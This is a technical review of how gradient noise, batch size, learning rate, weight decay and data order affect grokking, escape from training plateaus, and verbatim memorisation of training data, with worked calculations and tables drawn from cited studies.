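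The recovery with momentum is harder to attribute to regularisation, since momentum adds no penalty to the loss. Liu and colleagues used the usual momentum setting of 0.9, which makes the long-run effect of each gradient ten times as large. This is similar to raising the learning rate tenfold, which would also raise the noise-to-step ratio tenfold. Stronger noise may therefore free a network where weaker noise fails, as Damian and colleagues found with label noise, but the larger steps could also be responsible. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few updates with an enormous learning rate might also free a network trained with plain SGD, though they did not test this. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes later work that raised the effective learning rate again during training to speed up grokking and reduce the influence of early training data.

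### Grokking and weight decay

When the labels change, the network's old solution no longer fits them, which explains why training would move the network away from it. Grokking happens without any change to the labels. Power and colleagues first documented it in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic.

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with about 290,000 parameters on a typical task, adding two numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It had memorised the training pairs by about step 500, but took about 2,900 steps to reach 90% accuracy on the others.

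Weight decay mattered much more than batch noise in an experiment by Xu, who trained networks on four arithmetic operations with three random seeds each, using AdamW and a batch size of 512. All 12 networks generalised with weight decay. Without it, only one did, at step 41,700, even though the batch size was the same.

Weight decay can move a network that already fits its data because it keeps shrinking the weights after the loss gradient has almost vanished. If the general rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does, this shrinkage pushes the network towards the rule. *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) describes the parameter space as nested shells. Random starting parameters lie on an outer shell, memorising solutions on a smaller one inside it, and generalising solutions form the core. In this theory, weight decay pulls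 the parameters inwards, while η/B sets the strength of their random motion.

Tian gives a more detailed mechanism for two-layer networks in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. The output layer first fits the labels using the random features in the hidden layer. If the fit were perfect, no error would remain to train the hidden layer. Weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small for a perfect fit, and the remaining error gives the hidden layer a gradient roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. The hidden layer then slowly learns features that express the rule. In experiments on addition modulo 71, averaged over 15 seeds, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

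Grokking does not always require weight decay. Tian notes that Gromov observed it without regularisation in 2023, using a large initial learning rate. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), Gromov also observed it under full-batch gradient descent, so batch noise is not necessary either.

A long delay followed by a sudden improvement does not prove that the network crossed a barrier. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes linear models that grok after a delay that can be calculated from the sample size, the regularisation and the geometry of the problem. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues sped up grokking more than 50-fold by amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient. Batch noise changes from step to step, so this amplification reduces the noise's share of each update. The amplification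 also makes some updates larger, which could account for part of the speed-up.

### Fewer steps do not always mean an easier escape

A larger learning rate moves the network further in each update, so the network may generalise in fewer steps even if noise plays no part. Xu varied the learning rate over a 333-fold range with the batch size fixed. The table gives the average number of steps from the start of training until test accuracy first reached 90%, for the four operations that grokked. These counts include the steps the network took to memorise.

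| Learning rate η | Steps to 90% test accuracy | η × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | about 136,000 | 4.1 |
| 0.001 | about 2,700 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | about 200 | 2.0 |

The largest learning rate needed 680 times fewer steps than the smallest, but training time, measured as η × steps, only halved. The time needed to cross a barrier of fixed height should depend far more steeply on the learning rate. Under the Kramers–Arrhenius law, even an exponent of 1 at η = 0.01 would become 333 at η = 0.00003, making training about 10¹⁴⁴ times longer. That law is for SGD and these runs used AdamW, but a twofold change is still very hard to reconcile with a barrier that noise has to overcome.

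The total amount of weight decay fits the data better. AdamW's decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the decay strength, so ηλ × steps measures the total. Xu also trained a slower, three-layer network with η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.1, which needed about 570,000 steps to learn addition. The total is 2.85 for this network and 2.9 for the faster one, which had η = 0.001, λ = 1 and about 2,900 steps. The two settings differ in other ways and the slow one had only two runs, but the close match suggests that weight decay largely determined how long the networks took to learn.

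Xu also added random kicks to the weights after the network had memorised. The kicks were 50 to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step, but they did not make the network generalise sooner. Neither did kicks in directions chosen for their link to the curvature of the loss.

Comparing escape times across batch sizes has the same problem as the earlier comparisons of test accuracy, because larger batches use more examples in the same number of updates. A fair test of noise therefore has to compare escape times in updates, in examples and in learning rate times updates (η × steps).

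### A trap with a barrier

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ersoy and Wiesner, makes the strongest case that networks escape through noise. They built a trap using a three-layer linear network and data with two features, one slightly stronger than the other.

The trap comes from a penalty on the squared weights. If the network has learned a feature of strength s to size u, that feature contributes

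½(u − s)² + (3β/2)u^(2/3)

to the loss, where β is the strength of the penalty. Near u = 0 the penalty rises faster than the error falls. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, raising u from 0 to 0.001 cuts the error term by about 0.0008 but adds 0.0048 to the penalty. A network that has not learned the feature therefore has to climb before it can descend.

Ersoy and Wiesner used a penalty strong enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty to β = 0.32. With η = 0.08 and B = 64, the network took about 5,500 epochs to learn the weaker feature again. A network starting from random parameters learned both features in about 10 epochs. A network that began with neither feature took over 10,000 epochs and learned them one at a time.

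They then measured escape times at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit), as the Kramers–Arrhenius law predicts.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because B was 64 throughout and only the learning rate varied. If there were no barrier and the time were proportional to 1/η, a straight-line fit at the same five learning rates would still have an R² of about 0.91. Varying the batch size would distinguish the two explanations much better.

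The estimates of the barrier's height also disagree. The slope of the line implies 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003 from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in parameter space, but in their formula this correction is proportional to the temperature, so it shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Putting s = 0.8 and β = 0.32 into the loss above gives a third height, about 0.028, and gives the trapped state a loss about 0.02 lower than the other state's. Noise would then have been moving the network to a state with a higher training loss, so the landscape in the experiment may not be the one the theory describes.

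Another of their experiments looks more like ordinary grokking. With only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. But the batch size was again 64, so unless the batches contained repeated examples, each one held the whole training set and there was no gradient noise.

The trapped network had not memorised anything. A linear network cannot fit each noisy example separately, as Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge, and this one lacked a feature that it needed even for the training data. They suggest that apparent memorisation in larger networks may be an early stage of learning many features, which would make those networks more like the trapped one than they seem.

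### Plateaus that noise prolongs

In other experiments, noise delayed escape. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a small transformer to produce one of K possible answers to a string of characters. A second, shorter string, the selector, determined which answer was right. The network soon learned the K possible answers for each string but ignored the selector, so it gave each answer a probability of about 1/K. Its loss stayed near ln K for hundreds or thousands of steps, then dropped almost to zero.

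With a batch size of 128, raising the learning rate η nearly sevenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.002, increased the time the network spent on the plateau from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Because the batch size was fixed, the wait was 3.6 times as long in both steps and examples processed. Measured as η × steps, it was 24 times as long. At η = 0.005, the network never left the plateau.

The effect of batch size depends on whether one counts steps or training examples. The table gives results for K = 20 and η = 0.001. Sahasrabudhe labels the last column as tokens, but its values are steps multiplied by batch size, which gives the number of training examples processed.

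| Batch size | Steps to leave the plateau | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The smallest batch took 23 times as many steps as the largest, but only 1.4 times as many examples. The networks with intermediate batches needed the fewest examples, so the number needed did not always rise with noise.

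Most of these results come from a single random seed, and the waits varied a lot between seeds. In separate runs with three seeds and 10,000 training examples, the average wait was 5,950 steps at η = 0.003, 9,867 at 0.005 and 8,533 at 0.007. The slowdown at higher learning rates is less regular than the single-seed results suggest.

This plateau is not a memorising solution either. The network leaves it by learning the particular answer for each combination of string and selector, which is closer to memorising than to recovering from memorisation. The delay may therefore be more like the slower memorisation that Song and Ye found with small batches than like grokking.

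Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, tested five batch sizes and three learning rates on a different task, with eight runs for each combination. A small recurrent network read key-value pairs mixed with distracting tokens, then had to recall the value for a given key. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time before rising sharply.

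A statistical model of these 120 runs estimated the escape rate, which is the chance that a network still on the plateau will leave it in the next interval. This rate was proportional to about η^3.04 × (η²/B)^(−1.65), where η²/B measures the noise in an update. The exponents have the following consequences:

- Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate multiplies the escape rate by about 3.1.
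- Doubling the learning rate at a fixed batch size multiplies it by about 0.8, because the larger steps and the extra noise nearly cancel.
- Doubling both multiplies it by about 2.6, although η/B has not changed.

Larger batches also supply more examples per update. But batch size and learning rate clearly had unequal effects, so the learning rate times the number of examples cannot be all that mattered. Every batch contained fresh data, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise. The result is therefore good evidence that noise can prolong a plateau, but not evidence of how noise affects a network that has memorised.

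### Barriers and saddles

These results conflict less than they seem, because the networks started from different kinds of points in the loss landscape. Full-batch gradient descent with small steps never crosses a barrier to leave a minimum, so noise can only help it escape.

A saddle is a point where the slope is zero but the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so a network can leave it without noise. If the curvature in that direction is −a, each full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the saddle by 1 + ηa. With η = 0.1 and a = 0.005, the displacement takes about 13,800 steps to grow a thousandfold.

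Sahasrabudhe found that the transformer's plateau was a saddle of this kind. For K = 20, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the loss curved about 560 times less along the escape direction than along the most sharply curved direction.

Noise of constant strength would help a network leave a saddle by pushing it off the flat point. The effect can reverse if the noise is proportional to the displacement, as it was for the parameters that label noise shrank in diagonal linear networks. Suppose the examples' curvatures in the escape direction have a standard deviation of s. The displacement in a typical run then grows at a rate of about

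η(a − ηs²/(2B))

per step, where the subtracted term is the shrinkage due to noise. With η = 0.1, a = 0.005 and s = 1, growing a thousandfold takes:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,400 | 1,540,000 |
| 40 | 18,400 | 737,000 |
| 20 | 27,600 | 553,000 |
| 12 | 82,900 | 995,000 |
| 10 | no typical growth | – |

As the batch shrinks, the number of steps rises, while the number of examples first falls and then rises. The transformer's waiting times follow the same pattern. But this is only a simple model of SGD, and it does not establish why the transformer was slow.

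Sahasrabudhe suggests that most of the noise points in the steep directions and so does not push the network towards the exit. This could explain why noise does not help, but not why it causes a delay, because movements in different directions do not affect one another near a simple saddle.

The optimiser is another possible explanation. Both plateau studies used AdamW, whose steps shrink as the average squared gradient grows. Luo and colleagues show that this average equals the squared mean gradient plus the single-example variance divided by B. If the mean gradient is 0.01 and the single-example variance is 1, the average step is about 6% of η at B = 32 and 22% at B = 512. Small batches would therefore slow progress along a weak but consistent slope, whatever the shape of the landscape.

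A network that fits every training example perfectly differs from both kinds of trapped network. Without weight decay or another source of error, it has no slope to follow and no batch noise to move it, unless the solution is unstable. With weight decay, it may have a gentle slope towards a solution with smaller weights, which it can follow without noise. Noise should help most when a barrier blocks the way and the network still makes enough errors to sustain the noise.

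### Escape in the wrong direction

Even when a network can leave its basin, it may end up at a worse solution. In the modular addition example from the first section, Tian trained networks with Adam on 3,225 of the 16,129 possible pairs modulo 127. The networks found generalising solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005.

Tian explains this using an energy that measures how strongly a hidden unit's activity matches the training labels. During the main stage of feature learning, each unit climbs towards a local peak of this energy. With plenty of data, the peaks correspond to features that express the rule. With little data, there can also be memorising peaks, and these can be higher. Small steps keep a unit near a generalising peak, while large steps let it reach a higher, memorising one. The unit's energy is then higher, but the network does worse on new data.

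This may be why a large learning rate did no such harm in Xu's experiments, where the networks trained on half of all pairs instead of a fifth. Tian varied the learning rate but not the batch size, so the result may be due to step size alone. But the same risk applies to noise, since a network that can cross a barrier in one direction may also be able to cross back.

A network that gives memorised answers may also contain the rule. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* examined two-layer networks after full-batch training on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. The weights of each hidden unit formed a roughly periodic pattern. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect, even at 80% wrong labels. Removing the memorised part this way required no further training or gradient noise,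 but it did require knowing that the rule would appear as a frequency. A more general method, which sorted whole units into memorising and generalising groups, worked less well because most units did some of both.

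## Do small batches and large learning rates reduce verbatim copying of training data?

A model can do well on new data and still reproduce items from its training set, such as one person's phone number or a page of a novel. This kind of memorisation matters for privacy and copyright even if it doesn't lower test accuracy, so researchers measure it separately.

### How researchers measure copying

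*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) measures copying of long passages by giving a language model the start of a training text and comparing its continuation with the real one. The score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that occur in the same order in both continuations, with or without gaps, divided by the length of the real continuation. If the real continuation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the dog sat on a mat", the longest shared series is "the sat on mat" and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 because common words recur.

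Other tests require an exact match. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a sequence counts as memorised if the model produces its second 32 tokens without error when given the first 32. Any fixed threshold can mislead, though. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that if a language is predictable, a fluent model can pass such a test on text it hasn't memorised.

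Short secrets need a more sensitive measure. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" in the training data. They then ranked the planted number against all others of the same length by the probability the model gave them, and defined

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

With a billion candidates, exposure is about 30 if the planted number ranks first, 20 if it ranks thousandth, and typically about 1 if the model never saw it. A secret can have high exposure even if the model would rarely write it unprompted. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure for this reason, and also checks whether the secret appears in generated text.

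For image generators, the usual test is whether a generated image lies very close to a training image. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, compared images using features from a network designed to detect copies, and counted a similarity above 0.6 as a copy. Standard quality scores cannot replace this test because they compare whole collections of images. Marion and Wu found that generated images were about equally far from the training and test collections even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies.

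### Why good test results do not rule out copying

Carlini and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on five megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. They stopped at the lowest validation loss, before any overfitting. The network still completed the number when given its first few digits. One sentence has almost no effect on the average loss, so the memorisation was not visible in the validation loss.

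In a run on a smaller sample of the news, exposure rose as the test loss fell, and at epoch 10 exposure peaked and the test loss reached its minimum. Weight decay reduced overfitting in that setting without lowering exposure.

Early stopping at the lowest validation loss can give rare secrets the least protection. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 2,000 documents about job applicants, 20 of which asked for a random four-digit number that the text did not contain. When they trained on those 20 alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch. When they trained on the full set, the other documents kept validation loss falling for about ten epochs, and the model memorised the 20 numbers far more strongly.

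### Smaller batches, less copying

Carlini and colleagues also ran an early test of batch size. They trained recurrent networks of several sizes with one planted number, and averaged ten runs for each setting. The table gives exposure for three sizes. (They estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so it can exceed 30.)

| Batch size | 50 units | 100 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
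| 32 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 18.9 |
| 128 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| 256 | 12.3 | 21.0 | 28.8 |
| 512 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 26.0 |
| 1,024 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 27.0 |

For the network with 200 units, an exposure of 9 means that about two million candidates rank ahead of the planted number, while at a batch size of 128 the planted number ranks first. Networks of the same size ended with nearly the same training and test loss at every batch size, so differences in fit do not explain the gap in exposure. But if large batches needed more epochs to reach that loss, those networks were also trained on the planted number more times.

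Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in modern language models with one billion parameters. They trained the models on 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web pages and 2% from public-domain books. Groups of 500 book passages appeared between 1 and 128 times. The batch sizes were 60, 120, 180 and 240 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 0.5 to 2 million tokens.

Smaller batches led to less copying, most clearly for passages that appeared in training more than 32 times. The largest gap in Rouge-L was 0.15, or about 75 tokens of a 500-token continuation (Xu and colleagues give 90). For comparison, a standard 1B model scored 0.74 on passages that appeared 128 times and 0.18 on those that appeared eight times, which is no higher than for unrelated text.

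All the models processed the same number of tokens, so the smallest batch size gave 170,005 updates and the largest only 42,501. The large-batch model was also worse overall, with a validation perplexity of 22.86 against 18.71. Too little training would normally reduce copying, so it doesn't obviously explain why the large-batch model copied more. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of gradient noise from that of the number of updates, and Xu and colleagues offer both as explanations. Batches of 60 and 120 give the fairest comparison because their perplexities were almost equal (18.71 and 18.75), but the gap of 0.15 is between the smallest and largest batches.

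### Higher learning rates, more leakage

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a larger learning rate increased copying in fine-tuning, the opposite of what we would expect if noise reduced copying in general. They used student essays with labelled personal details, the applicant documents, and medical cases in which each diagnosis belonged to a unique patient code. For the last two, they tested the model without the document, so that it could answer correctly only from memory.

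The measure of leakage was how well a score separated private details in the training data from similar details the model never saw. A result of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If a random training detail outscores a random unseen one 75% of the time, the result is 0.5. One score was the probability the model gave to the detail. Another, target reference advantage, was the model's log-probability for the detail minus that of a second model, trained in the same way on the other half of the data. The subtraction removes whatever a model could learn from similar documents.

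Leakage rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series, each of which varied the rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005 while keeping the model size and amount of data fixed.

A higher rate might simply get further in the same time. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), higher rates led to excessive memorisation earlier, but lower ones led there too after longer training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used two controls for this:

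- They stopped every run at its own lowest validation loss. Higher rates did not train for more epochs. On the essays, the smallest model trained for nine or ten epochs at the lowest rate and three to five at higher ones, yet leaked least at the lowest.
- They compared runs at the same training loss. On 200 medical cases, the probability score showed less leakage at lower rates for every level of fit. Even after all the runs had driven the training loss to zero, the lowest and highest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4.

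The second control gave a weaker result with the reference-based score, with a gap of about 0.1 for a model with 160 million parameters and half that for one with 70 million. Much of the apparent increase in memorisation may therefore be a general rise in the model's confidence on its training data. An attacker who has only the released model can still exploit that confidence, so the privacy risk is real either way.

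Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the regularising effect of large learning rates does not extend to the details of single examples. Their evidence does not fully support this, because held-out loss got worse as the learning rate rose. They did not test a large rate that improves generalisation, which is the case Li and colleagues wanted to explain.

Another experiment in the same study conflicts with the batch-size results. At the same learning rate, training on one medical case at a time produced as much memorisation in a single pass as training on 16 at a time did in 70 epochs. On the essays, where private details make up a small part of each document, the larger batch produced more memorisation over its several epochs.

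### Copying in diffusion models

A diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss reproduces its training images, so unlike a classifier, it cannot fit its data perfectly and still generalise. Marion and Wu studied how models approach this minimum loss by training them on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, with batch sizes from 16 to 128 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004.

The onset of memorisation was defined as the point where the test loss separated from the training loss. The number of steps to onset was inversely proportional to batch size, so a batch size of 128 reached it in an eighth of the steps needed with a batch size of 16, after processing the same number of images. After onset, the share of copies also grew at about the same rate per image processed. Smaller batches therefore delayed copying when measured in steps, but not in epochs.

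Higher learning rates shortened the time to onset, but less than proportionally, so onset came later when measured as η × steps, though not necessarily after more epochs. The largest rate was close to the point where training diverged.

The clearest benefit of smaller batches and larger learning rates was in image quality. Marion and Wu measured how closely the generated images matched the distribution of real ones, and both changes improved the best match reached before memorisation began. Once copying had started, neither setting made much difference.

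Stability theory, including Wu and colleagues' theorem on large steps, describes the solutions where training can end. Marion and Wu point out that the best images appeared while the models were still far from such a solution, and that further training led to copying. They therefore call for a theory of how models change during training. In their view, real image generators avoid copying mainly because training stops early enough. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of images.

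These experiments used small datasets and one type of network, and Marion and Wu say it is unclear whether all the findings hold at larger scale.

### What might reconcile the results

Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch and measured word overlap, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models and measured probabilities. No study has varied both batch size and learning rate in training from scratch and in fine-tuning, using the same measures.

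Copying may depend on two competing effects, namely how strongly the model learns an item when it appears and how much of that learning later updates erase. Carlini and colleagues saw both when they tracked exposure after each batch. Exposure jumped whenever the batch contained the planted number, then tended to fall until the number appeared again.

*Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the erasing effect directly in image generators closely related to diffusion models. The researchers repeated certain target images a fixed number of times and varied the other images in the same class. The model reproduced 80.7% of the targets at least once when the class had 25 other images repeated 16 times each, and 18.0% when it had 400 different ones.

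To find out why, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same images and added the targets for only one copy. The difference between the copies' parameters is what the model learned from the targets. This difference also changes the gradient on the other images, which can then push the parameters back towards those of the copy trained without the targets. When they replaced this change in gradient in the repetitive set with the change from the varied set, the share of generated images that copied a target fell from 2.5% to 1.6%. The reverse swap raised the share from 0.4% to 1.2%. The change in gradient on the other images is therefore a cause of forgetting, but these experiments compared sets of images, not batch sizes or learning rates.

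A simple calculation shows how the same mechanism could make noisy training either increase or reduce copying. In plain SGD, one example moves the parameters by an amount proportional to η/B. If the loss on other data has curvature κ in that direction, each later update multiplies the displacement by about 1 − ηκ. After M other examples, which take M/B updates, what remains is proportional to

(η/B) exp(−κMη/B).

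If the other examples erase 10% of the displacement before the item appears again, quadrupling η/B makes the initial displacement four times as large but leaves 66% of it instead of 90%, so the remaining trace is 2.9 times as strong. If they erase 90%, the initial displacement is still four times as large, but 0.01% of it remains instead of 10%, so the trace is 1/250 as strong.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset, where each item soon repeats, would resemble the first case. Pretraining could resemble the second. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a passage seen 128 times reappeared on average after about 80,000 other sequences. The calculation leaves out the build-up over many appearances and the adaptive optimisers used in these studies. It also doesn't explain why batch size made no difference per image in the diffusion experiments.

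There is more direct evidence that limiting the effect of single examples reduces copying. Carlini and colleagues used a form of differentially private training, which shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise. Exposure fell from 31.0 to 2.8, while test loss rose from 1.17 to 1.26. The noise in that run was far too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the shortening may explain most of the drop in exposure. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a much worse trade-off in fine-tuning, where private training removed the leakage only by also removing most of what the model had learned.

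## What difference does the order of the data make?

If later updates erase part of what a network learned from an example, the example's place in the training sequence should matter. Developers can choose that sequence in four main ways. They can draw each batch independently from the whole training set, so an example may appear twice in an epoch or not at all. The usual practice is to reshuffle the data every epoch and split it into batches, which uses each example exactly once per epoch. Developers can also shuffle once and repeat the same sequence, or design a fixed sequence, for instance by sorting the examples.

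### Why order matters only when the parameters move

If the parameters barely move during a shuffled epoch, the noise in its steps cancels. For the four examples with gradients −3, −1, 1 and 7, in batches of one, every order moves the parameter by −4η in total. Four independent draws move it by −4η only on average, and their summed gradient has a standard deviation of about 7.5.

In practice each step changes the gradients that follow. Let g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ be the gradients at the start of the epoch, in the order of use, and let h₁ to h₄ be the curvatures of the same examples' losses. As in the two-batch epoch behind the modified loss, a step on example i changes a later gradient gⱼ by about −ηhⱼgᵢ. Up to terms in η², the whole epoch moves the parameter by

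−η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σ hⱼgᵢ,

where the second sum covers every pair in which example i comes before example j. The first term is the same for every order, so order has an effect only through the second.

Suppose every curvature is 1 and η = 0.1. Taking examples with gradients −3, −1, 1 and 7 in that order makes the second sum −10 and moves the parameter by −0.50. The reverse order makes the sum 22 and moves the parameter by −0.18. The exact movements are −0.49 and −0.20. The example with gradient 7 has more influence when it comes last because no later step undoes part of its effect.

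Repeating one order makes this influence permanent. In this example, the average loss is lowest when the parameter is at −1, measured from its starting point. After many epochs in the first order, the parameter settles at −1.43 at the end of each epoch, compared with −0.59 for the reverse order. Reshuffling every epoch gives −1 on average.

### The drift that reshuffling adds

Reshuffling also changes the average path, through the noise part of the penalty in the modified loss of Smith, Dherin and colleagues. For single-example batches, this penalty adds an extra movement per epoch of

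−(η²/4) × the slope of Σᵢ (gᵢ − g)²,

where g is the mean gradient. Independent draws have no such drift, because they can pick the same example twice in an epoch, which puts back the products hᵢgᵢ that a reshuffled epoch lacks.

Suppose the curvatures are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the example with gradient 7 has the largest. Four full-batch steps then move the parameter by −0.31. Four independent draws move it by the same amount on average, but a reshuffled epoch moves it by −0.37. The extra −0.06 reduces the spread of the gradients, because the largest gradient falls three times as fast as the others.

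*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) attributes this drift entirely to the dependence between batches. Noise that is independent from step to step, whether from sampling or added artificially, does not cause this drift in the average path at this order. It can still favour some solutions by a different mechanism, through how it scatters the parameters, as label noise does.

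Beneventano's theorem covers more realistic training than the modified loss does, because it requires only that the parameters move little during an epoch. In steep directions, ordinary descent outweighs the drift. On CIFAR-10, with η = 0.1 and B = 64, the penalty is roughly 39 times weaker in a direction with curvature 1 than in a flat one. The drift therefore acts mostly along flat directions, such as those of a connected surface of good fits. The theorem also holds on average over the possible shuffles when the data are shuffled only once. It gives the direction of the drift but not where training ends.

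In one experiment, Beneventano trained a small ReLU network on synthetic data with full-batch descent until it got stuck at a poor local minimum, then continued training with batches of one or two examples. The network escaped and reached the lowest possible training loss with both independent draws and reshuffling, but reshuffling got it there sooner and with smaller oscillations. Unlike a memorising solution, the local minimum fitted the training data badly. The escape did not depend on how the batches were ordered, since the network also escaped with independent draws.

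### Reshuffling and the speed of optimisation

Most theory about reshuffling asks how fast it lowers the training loss. Until recently there was an awkward gap, because the proofs that reshuffling beats independent draws for smooth convex losses needed tiny learning rates. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, closed it. Let L limit how fast each example's gradient can change, let D be the distance from the start to the best parameters, and let σ² be the variance of the examples' gradients there. After K epochs of single-example steps with η at most 1/(6L), the average of the parameters along the path has an expected excess training loss of at most, up to constants,

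D²/(ηNK) + ησ² × min(1, ηNL).

The known bound for independent draws is the same except that it lacks the final factor. That factor is never above 1, so the guarantee for reshuffling is never worse in order of magnitude. It is better only when η is below 1/(NL), which is 0.00002 for 50,000 examples and L = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two bounds have the same order.

Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026), in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-Size*, describe a related advantage of reshuffling for a class of problems that includes strongly convex losses. With a small constant learning rate η, SGD keeps fluctuating around the solution. Its mean squared distance from the solution is of order η with independent draws and of order η² with reshuffling.

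The theorems bound only how quickly the loss or the distance shrinks in a convex problem, where every minimum has the same training loss. They do not show how well different minima generalise. Liu's bound also shows no advantage when one set of parameters is best for every example at once, because σ² is then zero. This is true of any perfect fit, whether or not it memorises the data.

### Fixed, reshuffled and repacked text

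In repeated-text experiments, Min tested how data order affects generalisation by presenting the same billion tokens to the 1.5B model in three ways. The first kept the sequences, the batches and their order fixed in every epoch. The second kept the sequences but shuffled them into new batches. The third shuffled whole documents and packed them into new sequences of 4,096 tokens. Min tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method. The table gives the best validation loss, with the number of epochs in brackets.

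| Presentation | B = 64 | B = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed | 3.011 (16) | 3.205 (8) |
| Sequences reshuffled | 2.977 (20) | 3.124 (8) |
| Documents repacked | 2.971 (24) | 3.064 (24) |

Reshuffling lowered the loss by 0.034 at B = 64 and by 0.081 at B = 512. At B = 512, fixed batches also left a wider gap between training and validation loss. A fixed batch differs from the full dataset as much as a reshuffled one of the same size, so the amount of gradient noise in a single step cannot explain these differences. Reshuffling changed whether the model trained on the same groups of sequences in every epoch.

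Repacking changes the training examples themselves as well as their order. Suppose a document has 3,000 tokens. In one epoch it may fit inside a single sequence, so the model can use the document's opening when it predicts the end. In the next, a sequence boundary may fall after the first 1,000 tokens, and the model has to predict the other 2,000 without seeing the first 1,000. Each document also gets new neighbours. Because the model predicts the same words from different context, repacking is more like cropping images at random than shuffling them.

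At B = 512, repacking lowered the loss by a further 0.060 and moved the best stopping point from 8 epochs to 24. At B = 64, it lowered the loss by only 0.006, about twice the variation that Min found between different samples of text. This fits the pattern seen with other forms of regularisation, which help most when batches are large.

Even the first two rows of the comparison do not isolate the effect of order, because reshuffling sequences changes both which sequences share a batch and when each batch comes. Min notes that some earlier studies kept the batches fixed and shuffled only their order, but the comparison does not include that method.

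### Later batches are remembered better

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, kept the batches fixed and changed only their order. They trained a language model with 636 million parameters for one epoch on Wikipedia text, divided into eight large batches. They measured the final model's perplexity on each batch when that batch came first, second and so on, averaging over random orders of the other seven.

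The model predicted a batch better when the batch had come later in training, and the researchers confirmed this pattern by retraining. The study mainly aimed to estimate such effects without retraining, by using saved checkpoints to approximate how each Adam update would change if the data came in a different order. The pattern agrees with the four-example calculation, where the last example had the most influence, and with the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, where the model's memory of a planted secret faded between appearances.

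The order of the batches also affected performance on unseen text. Batches that resembled the test data helped more when they came late in training, while the position of dissimilar batches had little or no consistent effect. With the data divided into 256 batches, an order found by search gave a perplexity of 1.32, compared with 1.37 for a random order. These perplexities are implausibly low for ordinary prediction of Wikipedia text by a model this small, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

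Putting one batch late means putting another early, so this finding is about which examples a model memorises and does not show that any order reduces memorisation overall. The model was also trained for only a single pass, so it could not settle into a memorising solution and then leave it.

### Structured order in modular addition

*The Order Is The Message*, by Jordan LeDoux, makes the most dramatic claim about the effect of order. A two-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 9,973 from 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of the possible pairs. All runs used the same examples, optimiser and batch size (256), but the order of the examples differed.

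| Order | Result on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the number itself | 99.5% after 487 epochs |
| One random order, repeated | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| Reshuffled every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

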